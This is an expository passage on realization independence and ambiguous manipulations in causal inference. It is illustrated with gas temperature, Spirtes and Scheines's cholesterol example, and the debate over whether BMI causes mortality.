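# Realization independence: when a high-level variable can be intervened on with a uniform effect

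## Intervening on a variable that can be realized in more than one way

Realization independence is a condition on causal claims about quantities that summarize finer detail, such as the temperature of a gas. Many molecular arrangements give a gas the same temperature, so anyone who heats it to 300 kelvin also brings about one of those arrangements, normally without knowing which. Realization independence holds when every arrangement with that temperature has the same effect on the outcome in question, such as the pressure on the container walls. When the condition fails, the instruction "heat the gas to 300 kelvin" is incomplete, because the effect depends on how the gas is heated.

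In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher of science James Woodward (2020) requires high-level causes to satisfy realization independence. The same issue comes up for blood cholesterol, intentions, sea temperatures and the internal states of artificial neural networks. A gas is the easiest example, because physicists understand both its high-level description and its molecular detail.

### Causal models and interventions

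A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and equations for how some variables depend on others. A graph of the model has an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a gas in a closed container, a small model might have temperature *T* and volume *V* as causes of pressure, with the equation pressure = *nRT*/*V*, where *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant.

Interventionism is the view that *X* causes *Y* when some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention on *X* sets *X* to a value through an unconfounded change, one that affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*. The notation do(*X* = *x*) stands for the intervention that sets *X* to *x*, and P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) stands for the probability distribution of *Y* under that intervention.

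Quickly compressing a gas with a piston raises both its temperature and its pressure, but as an intervention on temperature it is confounded, because part of the rise in pressure comes from the smaller volume. Heating the gas in a rigid container in a hot bath avoids this problem because the volume stays constant. The bath also overrides whatever determined the temperature before, which corresponds to deleting the arrows into *T* on the graph and keeping the arrows out of it.

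### Realizers and the realization map

Temperature is a high-level variable: lower-level variables fix its value, and several lower-level states give the same value. The lower-level state of a gas, *l*, is a list of the position and momentum of every molecule, six numbers for each. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so the list has more than 10²⁴ entries. Any *l* that gives the gas temperature *t* is a realizer of *t*, and the realization map τ is the function that assigns to each lower-level state the high-level value it realizes. For *N* single-atom molecules of mass *m* it is

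τ(*l*) = (|*p*₁|² + |*p*₂|² + … + |*p*ₙ|²) / (3*Nmk*), with *n* = *N* in the last term,

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the momenta and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Positions do not enter at all, and the momenta enter only through the sum of their squares. Swap the momenta of two molecules, or speed one up and slow another down so that the sum stays put, and the result is a new realizer of the old temperature.

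A summary variable can capture everything that matters to an outcome, as an example with two molecules shows. Suppose each has mass *m* and moves along a line between two walls a distance *d* apart. A molecule with speed *v* hits the right-hand wall once every 2*d*/*v* seconds and delivers 2*mv* of momentum each time, so its force on the wall, averaged over a long enough time, is *mv*²/*d*. Speeds of 3 and 4 give a total average force of 25*m*/*d*, and so do speeds of 5 and 0. These two pairs of speeds are different realizers of the same temperature, and they have the same average effect on the wall.

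### The condition

Woodward's paper defends downward causation, which is causation from a higher-level variable to a lower-level one, and realization independence is part of his account of what such causation requires. An intervention that sets a cause to a value must have a "regular" or "uniform" effect, meaning that within some range of background circumstances, the same value of *Y* or the same stable probability distribution follows each time. But a vast number of molecular arrangements can realize *T* = *t*, so the effect is uniform only if all or almost all of them lead to the same value or distribution of *Y*. Otherwise, he writes, *T* "will not count as a cause (top-down or otherwise) of *Y*".

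In symbols, with *L* for the lower-level state, realization independence is the condition that

P(*Y* | do(*L* = *l*)) = P(*Y* | do(*L* = *l*′)) whenever τ(*l*) = τ(*l*′).

If this holds, P(*Y* | do(*T* = *t*)) has a definite meaning, namely the distribution of *Y* that any realizer of *t* would produce. If it fails, do(*T* = *t*) is an ambiguous manipulation, in the phrase of Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines: it leaves open which realizer comes about, and the realizers differ in their effects. One can still calculate an average effect, but only with the help of a realizer distribution, the probabilities with which a given way of setting *T* produces each realizer:

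The distribution of *Y* after setting *T* to *t* is an average over the realizers *l* of *t*, with each realizer's effect weighted by its probability under that intervention: P(*Y* | do(*T* = *t*)) = Σ P(*L* = *l* | do(*T* = *t*)) × P(*Y* | do(*L* = *l*)).

Under realization independence, the second factor is the same in every term, so the weights, which add up to one, do not affect the result. An engineer can therefore calculate the pressure in a heated tank without knowing whether a flame or an electric coil heated it.

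Whether the condition holds depends on the outcome. In the two-molecule gas, it holds for the average force on the wall but fails for the speed of the faster molecule, which is 4 in one realizer and 5 in the other. Woodward's own example is the specific heat of a gas, roughly the heat needed to warm a given quantity by one degree. Temperature and pressure are not enough to explain the facts about specific heats, which require quantum mechanics. He adds that a summary that works for one outcome may not work for another, however similar the two look, and that only empirical work can show whether it does.

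Realization independence also does not by itself make a variable a cause. For example, no realizer of 300 or 400 kelvin changes the number of atoms in a sealed tank of helium, so the condition holds trivially, but temperature does not cause the number of atoms. For temperature to cause *Y*, there must also be at least two temperatures, *t* and *t*\*, for which P(*Y* | do(*T* = *t*)) and P(*Y* | do(*T* = *t*\*)) differ. The cause and the effect must also be distinct, meaning that each can be set independently of the other. Temperature and the average kinetic energy of the molecules are not distinct in this sense, because τ ties them together. Woodward treats all these conditions as necessary and doubts that they are jointly sufficient.

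Blanchard (2023) attributes to Michael Baumgartner an objection to the idea of intervening on *T*. If a high-level property is distinct from its realizers, the objection goes, an intervention on the property would have to hold the realizers fixed. That is impossible, just as nobody can warm a gas while keeping the momentum of every molecule unchanged. High-level properties would therefore cause nothing. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the requirement to hold the realizers fixed. On his view, an intervention on a high-level variable simultaneously changes the realizer in a way consistent with the variable's new value, and the realizer is not a confounder.

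The comparison with volume supports him. An experimenter can vary temperature while holding volume fixed, so it makes sense to ask how much of a rise in pressure is due to each. No experiment could separate temperature from the motions that make it up. That reply would be harder to defend if different realizers of 300 kelvin pushed on the walls with different force, which realization independence rules out. In that case, part of the effect would depend on which realizer was present, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to temperature.

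### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward presents the condition as an instance of something more general, which he calls conditional independence or conditional irrelevance. Let *L* be a large set of detailed variables, *U* a much smaller set of high-level ones, and *E* the outcome to explain. *L* is irrelevant to *E* conditional on *U* when

1. some interventions on *L* change *E*;
2. some interventions on *U* change *E*;
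3. with *U* held at a value by intervention, further interventions on *L* that are consistent with that value make no difference to *E*.

Let *L* be the microstate of the gas and *U* its temperature *T*. The interventions on *L* that are consistent with *T* = *t* are those that exchange one realizer of *t* for another, so clause 3 is the equation for realization independence. Clause 2 requires that at least two temperatures differ in their effects. Clause 1 follows from clauses 2 and 3, because if two temperatures differ in their effects and clause 3 holds, any realizer of the first differs in its effect from any realizer of the second.

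The general version allows several high-level variables at once, which is necessary for describing a gas. Two microstates with the same temperature in containers of different sizes do not produce the same pressure. Temperature can therefore have a uniform effect on pressure only if volume and amount of gas are held fixed. Otherwise, *U* must include all three variables, and these few numbers then replace more than 10²⁴.

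Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than multiple realizability, which requires only that a high-level value have more than one realizer. A temperature could have many realizers that each affect the pressure differently. As Woodward notes, the high-level theory would then not be autonomous, meaning that it would depend on lower-level information.

"Independence" in clause 3 concerns what would happen under interventions. Woodward explicitly excludes a statistical reading, on which the clause would mean that, among gases at the same temperature, the microstate carries no further information about the pressure. He repeats the point in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), where he says that the high-level variables screen off the low-level ones in this interventionist sense. Either kind of independence can hold without the other.

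Suppose every gas in a data set was heated by a heat bath and has had time to settle. The data then include no gas whose molecules all move straight up and down, so they don't show that such a gas would exert pressure on the floor and ceiling but not on the side walls. The microstate looks statistically irrelevant to pressure, even though intervening on it can change the pressure. Conversely, suppose a laboratory fills its small containers from one supply and its large ones from another, and each supply leaves its own faint pattern in the molecular motion. In the laboratory's records, the pattern predicts pressure even among gases at the same temperature, because it is correlated with container size. Yet imposing the pattern on the gas in a given container might not change the pressure.

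### What "almost all" means

The up-and-down gas is a counterexample to the exact form of realization independence. It can have any temperature, but it exerts no pressure on the side walls and three times the usual pressure on the floor. Woodward allows for such cases when he says that the effect of a microstate on the macroscopic variables depends entirely on aggregate behaviour "except for a measure zero set of cases".

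Measure generalizes length, area and volume. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area, though it contains infinitely many points. Likewise, the perfectly vertical microstates have zero volume in the space of all realizers of a given temperature. Treating every exceptional microstate this way is a slight idealization for a real gas, which has a finite number of molecules. The microstates in which the molecules fly almost vertically, or are all in the left half of the tank, have a small but nonzero volume. With 100 molecules, the share of microstates with everything on the left is one half to the power 100, which is less than 10⁻³⁰. With a mole of gas, the share has more than 10²³ zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

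The remaining microstates produce nearly, but not exactly, the same pressure. The pressure on a given wall depends on how much of the molecules' energy lies in motion toward and away from that wall. If we ignore collisions and pick a realizer at random from all those with the same total energy, that share is one third, with a typical relative error of about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of molecules. For a mole of gas, the error is a part or two in a trillion. For two molecules in a three-dimensional box, the error is as large as the effect, so temperature has no uniform effect on the pressure of such a gas. Temperature therefore qualifies as a cause of pressure partly because an ordinary gas has so many molecules.

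Exceptions that occupy a small volume are also not necessarily improbable. A hot bath jostles the molecules at random and has practically no chance of producing the vertical gas, but a machine that fires atoms in parallel would produce it on every run. Saying that the exceptions do not matter therefore assumes something about how people, or nature, set the temperature. Woodward points out in another connection that thermodynamic temperature applies only to a collection of molecules at equilibrium. The vertical gas would then have no temperature and would not be a counterexample, but this only moves the exception from the condition into the definition of τ, without changing the physics.

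Woodward regards complete irrelevance as a limiting case, though perhaps less rare than some philosophers suppose, and lists several ways to relax it:

- It may hold for most or almost all values of the variables, or for the values most likely to occur, "perhaps around here right now".
- Where it fails, it may nearly hold, so that the high-level variables account for most of the variation in *E* that the detailed variables account for.
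- It may hold on one scale of time, space or energy and not on another. Molecules that start out in the left half of a tank soon fill the whole of it, and an instrument that responds slowly enough will miss the difference.

Each of these concessions readmits some ambiguity into the manipulation, and he accepts that there is a trade-off.

### Partial autonomy

How much of this can a high-level science tolerate before its independence from physics is only apparent? Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, takes up Woodward's idea to answer that question. Her thesis is that autonomy comes in degrees, and that philosophers have gone wrong by assuming that anything short of full independence is an illusion. Let *b* be a microfact, *B* the macrofact that it realizes, and *A* a further macrofact. Then *A* is autonomous from *b* given *B* when

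P(*A* | *b*) > P(*A*), and P(*A* | *B* & *b*) ≈ P(*A* | *B*).

These are ordinary conditional probabilities, without do( ), because Robertson wants a definition that covers laws and the evolution of systems over time as well as causes. Since *b* guarantees *B*, the second formula means that every realizer of *B* gives *A* about the same probability. This is the statistical counterpart of realization independence, but it is too weak on its own for a strictly causal claim, as the two laboratory cases show.

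The autonomy she describes is partial in three respects. First, the microfacts always matter unconditionally, because a large enough change in the motion of the molecules also changes the temperature. Second, there may be "deviant" microstates, which realize *B* but do not lead to *A*, which is why the second formula uses ≈ instead of =. Third, autonomy belongs to particular facts rather than to whole theories. The ideal gas law holds whether the underlying mechanics is classical or quantum, but describing cold, dense gases requires quantum mechanics.

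According to Robertson, background conditions can often exclude the deviant microstates. In statistical mechanics, these conditions are a suitably simple initial state, without finely balanced correlations between the particles, and a limit on how long the prediction has to hold. She holds that an approximation that could be tightened in this way does not undermine the high-level claim, even if nobody tightens it. She contrasts this with the claim that total cholesterol causes heart disease, which no background condition would make accurate.

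Robertson holds that the irrelevance of the lower-level details is a fact about the world and does not depend on human limitations. Woodward agrees, but thinks those limitations explain why people use temperature. Nobody can solve the equations of motion for 10²³ molecules or measure their starting positions. Using temperature instead works because of what gases are like.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, quotes Woodward's earlier claim that upper-level causal claims sometimes "provide better explanations than lower level claims". His argument from conditional irrelevance is meant to show only that using the high-level variable is permissible, because it leaves out nothing that makes a difference to the outcome. In the two-molecule gas, someone who knows that the squares of the speeds add up to 25 can work out the average force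 exactly as well as someone who knows that the speeds are 3 and 4. The second person has a redundant detail, but Woodward does not count that against the explanation. On this view, a full molecular account of the pressure in a heated tank, if anyone could write one down, would be no worse than the account in terms of temperature.

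## Total cholesterol and heart disease

Temperature can replace the molecular details of a gas because the pressure hardly depends on which realizer is present. Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a similar summary of the risk of heart disease. The total combines the cholesterol in two kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). LDL promotes heart disease and HDL, on the usual account, protects against it. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), when experimenters used diets to raise or lower patients' total cholesterol, higher totals reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others. A diet can raise the total by raising either LDL or HDL, so the experimenters were not all making the same intervention.

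Spirtes and Scheines (2004) built an example on this case, with invented probabilities, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. It has become the standard illustration of how realization independence fails. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) uses a version of it to motivate methods that do not require realization independence.

### Two ways to have medium cholesterol

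In the example, HDL and LDL are each either High or Low. HDL is High in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. Total cholesterol (TC) is Low when both are Low, High when both are High, and Medium when only one is High.

| HDL | LDL | TC | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
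| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Nothing in the example confounds HDL or LDL with heart disease, so the last column applies whether or not an intervention set people's levels. Low and High total cholesterol each have one realizer. Medium has two, and heart disease is eight times as likely with one as with the other.

Weighting each probability by its share of the population gives the overall rate of heart disease:

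0.48 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.484.

Among people with Medium total cholesterol, the rate of heart disease is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61. It is this high because about 73% of them have the dangerous combination of low HDL and high LDL. A survey would therefore show a higher rate at Medium than at Low (0.4) or High (0.3).

### What a trial would find

Suppose a researcher now runs a trial with a diet that brings everyone in one group to Medium. Let *q* be the proportion of the group in whom the diet produces low HDL and high LDL. The others get high HDL and low LDL. The realizer distribution is then *q* and 1 − *q*, and the rate of heart disease in the group is

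0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.7*q*.

A diet with *q* = 0.9 gives a rate of 0.73, and a diet with *q* = 0.2 gives 0.24. If each trial also has a group with Low total cholesterol, where the rate is 0.4 on any diet, the researchers will disagree even about the direction of the effect. Those running the first trial will report that lowering cholesterol from Medium to Low prevents heart disease, and those running the second will report that it causes heart disease. The effect changes direction at *q* = 3/7. A meta-analysis that gave the two trials equal weight would put the rate at Medium at 0.485, almost exactly the population rate, so bringing everyone to Medium would appear to make no difference.

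Researchers could not tell from either trial that patients' risks differ, because each patient contributes only a cholesterol reading of Medium and a yes or no for heart disease. If *q* is 0.5, half the patients have a risk of 0.8 and half a risk of 0.1, so about 45% fall ill. The same would happen if every patient had a risk of 0.45. Recruiting more patients does not help. With 10,000 patients, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way, but another diet could change the rate by 30 points.

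Randomization does not remove the ambiguity either. It removes confounding by making the two groups alike before the diet begins, but the ambiguity does not come from confounding. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, stresses that the ambiguity would remain even if the interventions were ideal. A statistician also cannot remove it by adjusting for HDL, as one would for a confounder. With HDL held fixed, the only way to change total cholesterol is to change LDL, so the question is no longer about total cholesterol.

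Conflicting trials are some evidence that a variable has no single effect, but as Dong points out, two studies can also disagree because one of the interventions was not ideal. For example, one diet might also cut salt and so affect the heart through blood pressure. Researchers would then have reason to correct for the salt, whereas they may have to replace a variable that has no single effect with its components. Dong does not think they must replace every such variable. Coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases, so a researcher may reasonably tolerate some variation among realizers, but probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 are too far apart to defend in this way.

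### Answering the question

What, then, is the effect of setting total cholesterol to Medium? Spirtes and Scheines consider several possible answers:

- Give the whole range of effects, here 0.1 or 0.8 depending on the realizer. Without further information, they consider this the most informative answer.
- Put prior probabilities on the underlying variables and calculate an average.
- Answer "can't tell", since the question does not determine a probability.
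- Give one of the possible values, such as 0.1, without mentioning the others.

They call the last of these misleading, because someone else who sets total cholesterol to Medium might get a completely different result. A randomized trial also gives this kind of answer. The trial's number is a valid measure of what its own diet does, but it is a mistake to leave out the diet and report "24% at medium cholesterol". A doctor might then use that figure to justify a drug that raises LDL.

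Giving the range avoids the mistake, but only someone who knows about HDL and LDL can give it. Spirtes and Scheines think it plausible that experimenters often would not know that the underlying variables exist or that their own manipulation is ambiguous. They suggest that this could help explain why experiments in psychology and medicine fail to replicate, and why observational and experimental studies disagree.

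### When the effect is determinate

A high-level variable with several realizers does not always cause this trouble. In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the probabilities of heart disease, to 0.1 when total cholesterol is Low, 0.3 when it is Medium and 0.8 when it is High. Both realizers of Medium now give 0.3, so the trial formula becomes 0.3*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is 0.3 for every *q*. All diets that produce Medium therefore give the same probability of heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines call this effect *determinate*. In the terms of the previous section, realization independence holds for heart disease.

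But this changes the biology so that HDL no longer protects anyone. High HDL raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 when LDL is low, exactly as high LDL does when HDL is low.

The example also includes two other illnesses. Disease 1 depends only on HDL, with a probability of 0.9 if HDL is High and 0.2 if it is Low. Disease 2 depends only on LDL, with a probability of 0.8 if LDL is High and 0.3 if it is Low. A diet that produces Medium cholesterol therefore gives a rate of 0.9 − 0.7*q* for Disease 1 and 0.3 + 0.5*q* for Disease 2. Even in the second example, where Medium cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease, its effects on these two illnesses are not determinate because they depend on the diet.

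### Ambiguity in causal discovery

Experimenters may not know that a variable is ambiguous, so it would be useful to detect the ambiguity from data. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph from statistical data, often without experiments. Spirtes and Scheines rely on two standard principles in this field.

Under the Causal Markov Principle, each variable in a set is independent of its non-effects, conditional on its direct causes, provided the set includes every common cause of any two of its variables. For example, once we know a person's HDL, learning about their LDL, heart disease or Disease 2 gives us no further information about Disease 1.

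The Causal Faithfulness Principle is the converse assumption that the data contain no conditional independencies except those that follow from the graph by the Markov Principle. It rules out effects that cancel exactly. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure directly and also lowers it by the same amount through weight loss. The drug and blood pressure would be statistically independent, and an algorithm that looks for independencies would miss both effects. Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that two separate effects would have to match perfectly to cancel. For several common families of models, the parameter values that produce such a match have measure zero.

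Suppose a researcher measures total cholesterol, heart disease and the two other diseases, but not HDL or LDL. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are independent in the population but dependent among people with Medium total cholesterol. Under the first example's parameters, 78% of those without Disease 1 have Disease 2, compared with 49% of those with Disease 1. The absence of Disease 1 suggests low HDL, and someone with Medium cholesterol and low HDL must have high LDL, which promotes Disease 2.

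Two causes of a common effect produce the same pattern. Rain and a lawn sprinkler may be independent, but if the grass is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler was probably on. An algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations will therefore treat total cholesterol as a common effect, like the wet grass. It will draw arrows into total cholesterol from the diseases, or from hidden causes that they share with it, and infer that changing total cholesterol has no effect on either disease. This is wrong, because raising HDL in someone whose cholesterol is Low brings the total to Medium and increases the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9.

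Spirtes and Scheines work out what an algorithm can reliably conclude about each of the twelve possible effects among the four measured variables when there may be hidden common causes. In the table below, the entry before each arrow gives the conclusion if we assume manipulations are unambiguous, and the entry after it gives the conclusion if they may be ambiguous.

| Effect of | on | First example | Second example |
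|---|---|---|---|
| TC | Disease 1, Disease 2 | none → can't tell | none → can't tell |
| Heart disease | Disease 1, Disease 2 | none → can't tell | none → none |
| TC | Heart disease | can't tell → can't tell | P(HD given TC) → P(HD given TC) |
| Heart disease | TC | can't tell → can't tell | none → none |
| Disease 1 or 2 | the other | none → none | none → none |
| Disease 1 or 2 | TC, heart disease | can't tell → can't tell | can't tell → can't tell |

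In the first example, allowing for ambiguity changes four answers from "none" to "can't tell". Two of the original answers, about the effects of total cholesterol, were false. The other two were true, since heart disease does not cause the other diseases. But heart disease is associated with both diseases in the same way as total cholesterol is, so the data cannot rule out that heart disease is also an ambiguous summary of hidden variables.

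In the second example, only the two false answers are lost. Heart disease is now independent of the other two diseases given total cholesterol, which supports more conclusions. In particular, the observed rate of heart disease among people with Medium cholesterol, 0.3, is also the rate to expect if an intervention sets cholesterol to Medium. In the first example, the observed rate of 0.61 would be the right prediction only for a diet with the same *q* as the population.

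### Faithfulness and the matching probabilities

The second example conflicts with the Faithfulness Principle. If the effect of total cholesterol is determinate, HDL and LDL are independent of heart disease conditional on total cholesterol. But the graph has arrows from HDL and LDL to heart disease, which do not imply this independence. It holds only because the probability of heart disease happens to be 0.3 for both realizers of Medium. Taken strictly, the principle therefore entails that total cholesterol never has a determinate effect on heart disease, and an algorithm that relied on it would rule out such an effect in advance. Spirtes and Scheines instead adopt a modified principle that permits the independencies that come with determinate manipulations.

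How broad this exception is depends on why the realizers agree. If two biological pathways have separate strengths, an exact match would be a coincidence, and the measure-zero argument has some force. But some mechanisms respond only to the total. For example, a doctor who sees only a patient's total cholesterol, and prescribes a drug whenever it is high, will prescribe the same drug whether HDL or LDL accounts for most of the total. That agreement is not a coincidence. The two-molecule gas is similar, since the average force depends only on the sum of the squared speeds. So even though determinate effects are rare among arbitrary assignments of probabilities, they need not be rare in nature.

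Spirtes and Scheines find that existing algorithms still give correct output for these two examples if one reinterprets it by a few simple rules that slightly weaken the conclusions. This does not work in general. If Disease 1 and Disease 2 are dependent, and become independent only conditional on another measured variable, no simple reinterpretation is both reliable and informative about determinate effects. In every such case they had examined, the data contained a sign of the problem, so an algorithm could check for it and return "can't tell". They had no general account of when such a sign exists, and left open whether a feasible algorithm could be both correct and informative without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous.

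### The choice of variables

Ambiguity is one of several problems caused by describing a system in unsuitable variables. Spirtes begins *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* with redescriptions that lose no information. For example, height and weight can be replaced by their sum and difference, from which both can be recovered.

Even these translations can violate the Causal Markov Principle, which forbids associations without any causal connection. Take two particles whose positions, *P*₁ and *P*₂, are independent, each with a variance of 1, and describe them by *C* = 2*P*₁ + *P*₂ and *D* = *P*₁ + 2*P*₂. The new variables each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Neither causes the other, and the positions are not hidden common causes, because *C* and *D* are only another way of describing those positions at the same moment. Allowing for associations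 that come from redescription repairs the principle, but then, in linear models with normally distributed noise, an association between two variables is no longer evidence about whether they are causally related. When one of the original variables causes the other, the translated pair can form a causal loop with correlated noise, and Spirtes knew of no algorithm that was provably reliable for graphs with both features.

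Total cholesterol is worse than these cases because it also discards information. Nobody can recover HDL and LDL from their sum. Spirtes isolates the resulting ambiguity with two independent binary variables. These could be two switches, with *C* recording whether they are in different positions. A person can change *C* by flipping either switch and leaving the other alone. If the model contains *C* and the left switch, "change *C* alone" means flipping the right switch, and if it contains *C* and the right switch, it means flipping the left one. With only *C* in the model, there is no reason to prefer either reading.

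The same is true of a simple linear model of cholesterol. Suppose that each unit of LDL adds *b* to the risk of heart disease and each unit of HDL subtracts *c*. Raising the total by one unit then changes the risk by

- *b*, if HDL stays fixed;
- −*c*, if LDL stays fixed;
- (*b* − *c*)/2, if the difference between them stays fixed.

Spirtes says he would not be surprised by a drug that did the last of these, changing total cholesterol and leaving the difference alone, though it may look artificial. Which variables change separately depends on the action, and people often prescribe a drug or pass a law without knowing which ones it will change separately. Spirtes remarks in passing that the ambiguity does not seem to arise in linear models with normally distributed noise. That is hard to reconcile with these three answers, which agree only if *b* = −*c*, that is, if a unit of HDL has the same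 effect as a unit of LDL.

### Detecting an ambiguous variable

Independence tests alone cannot distinguish total cholesterol from a real common effect of the two diseases. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that this makes two standard discovery algorithms, PC and FCI, give wrong results, and look for further evidence in the noise.

In their framework, each ordinary variable has its own *shock*, a random influence that is independent of all the other shocks. HDL, LDL and each disease have one. A shock also affects everything downstream of its variable, so the HDL shock affects Disease 1 as well as total cholesterol. But total cholesterol has no shock of its own, because HDL and LDL fully determine its value. Wet grass usually would have one, because someone may have spilled a bucket of water on it. Casini and colleagues consider two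 independent variables that are both associated with a third and become dependent conditional on it. They prove that if the third variable has no shock of its own, it is an ambiguous summary of exactly two hidden variables. They assume that shocks add to a variable's other causes, and that Markov and Faithfulness hold for the underlying variables.

Real data would seldom meet these conditions exactly. An error in measuring total cholesterol would look like a separate shock, as would a third component of cholesterol that affected neither disease. If the researcher has measured dairy consumption, a cause of LDL, instead of Disease 2, the theorem does not apply, and the method can only mark total cholesterol as possibly ambiguous. The researcher also has to find the shocks. Casini and colleagues suggest independent component analysis, a statistical technique that separates mixed signals when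 the sources are not normally distributed, but they do not develop the idea. In the cholesterol example, the technique would have to find four shocks in data on three variables.

The task is easier for a researcher who has the detailed measurements and wants to know whether combining them is safe. In *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) propose scores for how well the independencies among the combined variables fit those among the originals. Total cholesterol would do badly on such a comparison because the two diseases are independent given HDL and LDL but dependent given the total. Their procedure, Adag, adjusts how the variables are combined until a chosen score reaches the desired level, then runs an ordinary causal discovery algorithm on the result.

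A good score makes the inferred graph more trustworthy, but it does not show that interventions on the combined variable have a uniform effect. Ninad and colleagues advise estimating effects only from the original variables, here HDL and LDL, unless there is a separate reason to believe that the combined variable is a consistent abstraction.

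## Body weight and mortality

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors usually call adults with a BMI of 30 or more obese, and epidemiologists often estimate how many deaths obesity causes. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? The Importance of Well-Defined Interventions to Answer Causal Questions* (2008), Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that such estimates do not answer a definite question, because people can change their BMI in many ways that affect mortality differently.

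Like total cholesterol, BMI combines components that may affect health differently. But diet, exercise and surgery, which can change BMI, also affect health independently of weight. Much of the dispute that followed is about whether these side effects are a reason not to consider BMI a cause.

### Three imaginary trials

*Paper 1* (Jones, 2024) summarizes Hernán and Taubman's argument, which begins with three imaginary randomized trials. In each trial, one group carries on as usual. The other group has to exercise in the first trial, diet in the second, and do both in the third. All three programmes lower BMI and mortality, but mortality differs from trial to trial. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) illustrates this with made-up figures in which exercise prevents 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000, both together 120,000,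 and liposuction none. Hernán and Taubman add that two methods may lead to different outcomes even if they bring the same person to the same BMI.

A government could simply choose the programme that saves the most lives, without ever knowing "the effect of BMI". Now suppose a researcher surveys the population instead, compares death rates among obese and non-obese people, and adjusts for other risk factors. The survey gives a single number for the effect of obesity, which none of the trials could do. According to Jones, Hernán and Taubman see two ways to interpret that number:

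- All ways of changing BMI have the same effect on mortality. This is unlikely to be true.
- The number describes a complicated intervention that changes the causes of BMI among obese people to match their distribution among everyone else. Nobody is likely to be able to carry this out.

They conclude that researchers who want to inform policy may do better to study behaviour that people can modify, such as diet and exercise.

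### Potential outcomes and consistency

Hernán and Taubman use the potential outcomes framework, in which *Y*(*a*) is the outcome a person would have under treatment *a*. If 1 stands for a drug and 0 for a placebo, each patient has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0), and the difference between them is the drug's effect on that patient. Researchers cannot observe both outcomes for the same patient, so they estimate the average difference by comparing groups.

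To do this, they need an assumption that connects potential outcomes to data. Let *A* be the treatment a person actually receives and *Y* the outcome they actually have. The consistency assumption is that

if *A* = *a*, then *Y* = *Y*(*a*).

This presupposes that *Y*(*a*) has a single value, although it looks like a tautology. Suppose Anna would survive the next ten years if she reached a BMI of 25 by exercising, but would die if she reached it by smoking. Then *Y*(25) has no single value for her. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start will stop within weeks and others will continue for months, with or without formula, so "starting" may not determine what the baby weighs at three months.

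VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, call the presupposition the "no-multiple-versions-of-treatment assumption". It is slightly stronger than realization independence, which concerns probabilities rather than individual outcomes. If one patient would survive only by dieting and another only by exercising, either method gives a death rate of 50%, but each patient's outcome at a BMI of 25 depends on the method.

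A vague treatment also makes confounding harder to handle. A researcher who studies weight loss should adjust for exercise if it merely tends to accompany a low BMI, because it is then a confounder, but if exercise is how people are supposed to lose the weight, adjusting for it removes part of the treatment. Researchers who respond by adjusting for everything that might affect both weight and death soon run out of people to compare, because few obese and non-obese people are alike in all those respects.

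### What researchers can estimate

Suppose ten-year mortality is 10% for people who stay obese, and for people with a BMI of 25 it depends on how they keep their weight down. The figures below are invented, and the people in the two towns are otherwise alike.

| Method | Ten-year mortality | Share in town A | Share in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 6% | 50% | 20% |
| Diet | 8% | 30% | 30% |
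| Smoking | 14% | 20% | 50% |

Mortality among people with a BMI of 25 is 8.2% in town A and 10.6% in town B. Surveys would therefore show that obesity raises mortality by 1.8 percentage points in town A and lowers it by 0.6 points in town B. Each figure is correct for the mix of methods used in that town.

VanderWeele and Hernán show that researchers can still estimate several effects when a treatment has multiple versions. The effects require different assumptions:

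- The overall effect of a treatment, with people using whichever version they ordinarily would. A trial that randomly tells some people to lose weight, by any method they like, estimates the overall effect of that instruction. It need not record the methods or explain why people chose them.
- The effect of one version compared with another, such as exercise compared with diet. Here researchers must know who used which method. They must also measure whatever affects both the choice and the outcome, since healthier people may be more likely to choose exercise.
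- The effect under a mix that the researcher specifies, such as 60% exercise and 40% diet. This normally requires the same information, because the researcher has to estimate the outcome of each version before averaging.

In the survey, the version comes before the treatment, since people exercise or smoke first and have a BMI of 25 as a result. Let *K* be the version and *C* the measured background characteristics, such as age and income. Assume that each version has a single potential outcome, *Y*(*a*, *k*), and that among people with the same *C*, neither BMI nor method is associated with these potential outcomes. Then the average outcome among people with treatment *a* and characteristics *c* is

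E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *C* = *c*] = Σ P(*K* = *k* | *A* = *a*, *C* = *c*) × E[*Y*(*a*, *k*) | *C* = *c*],

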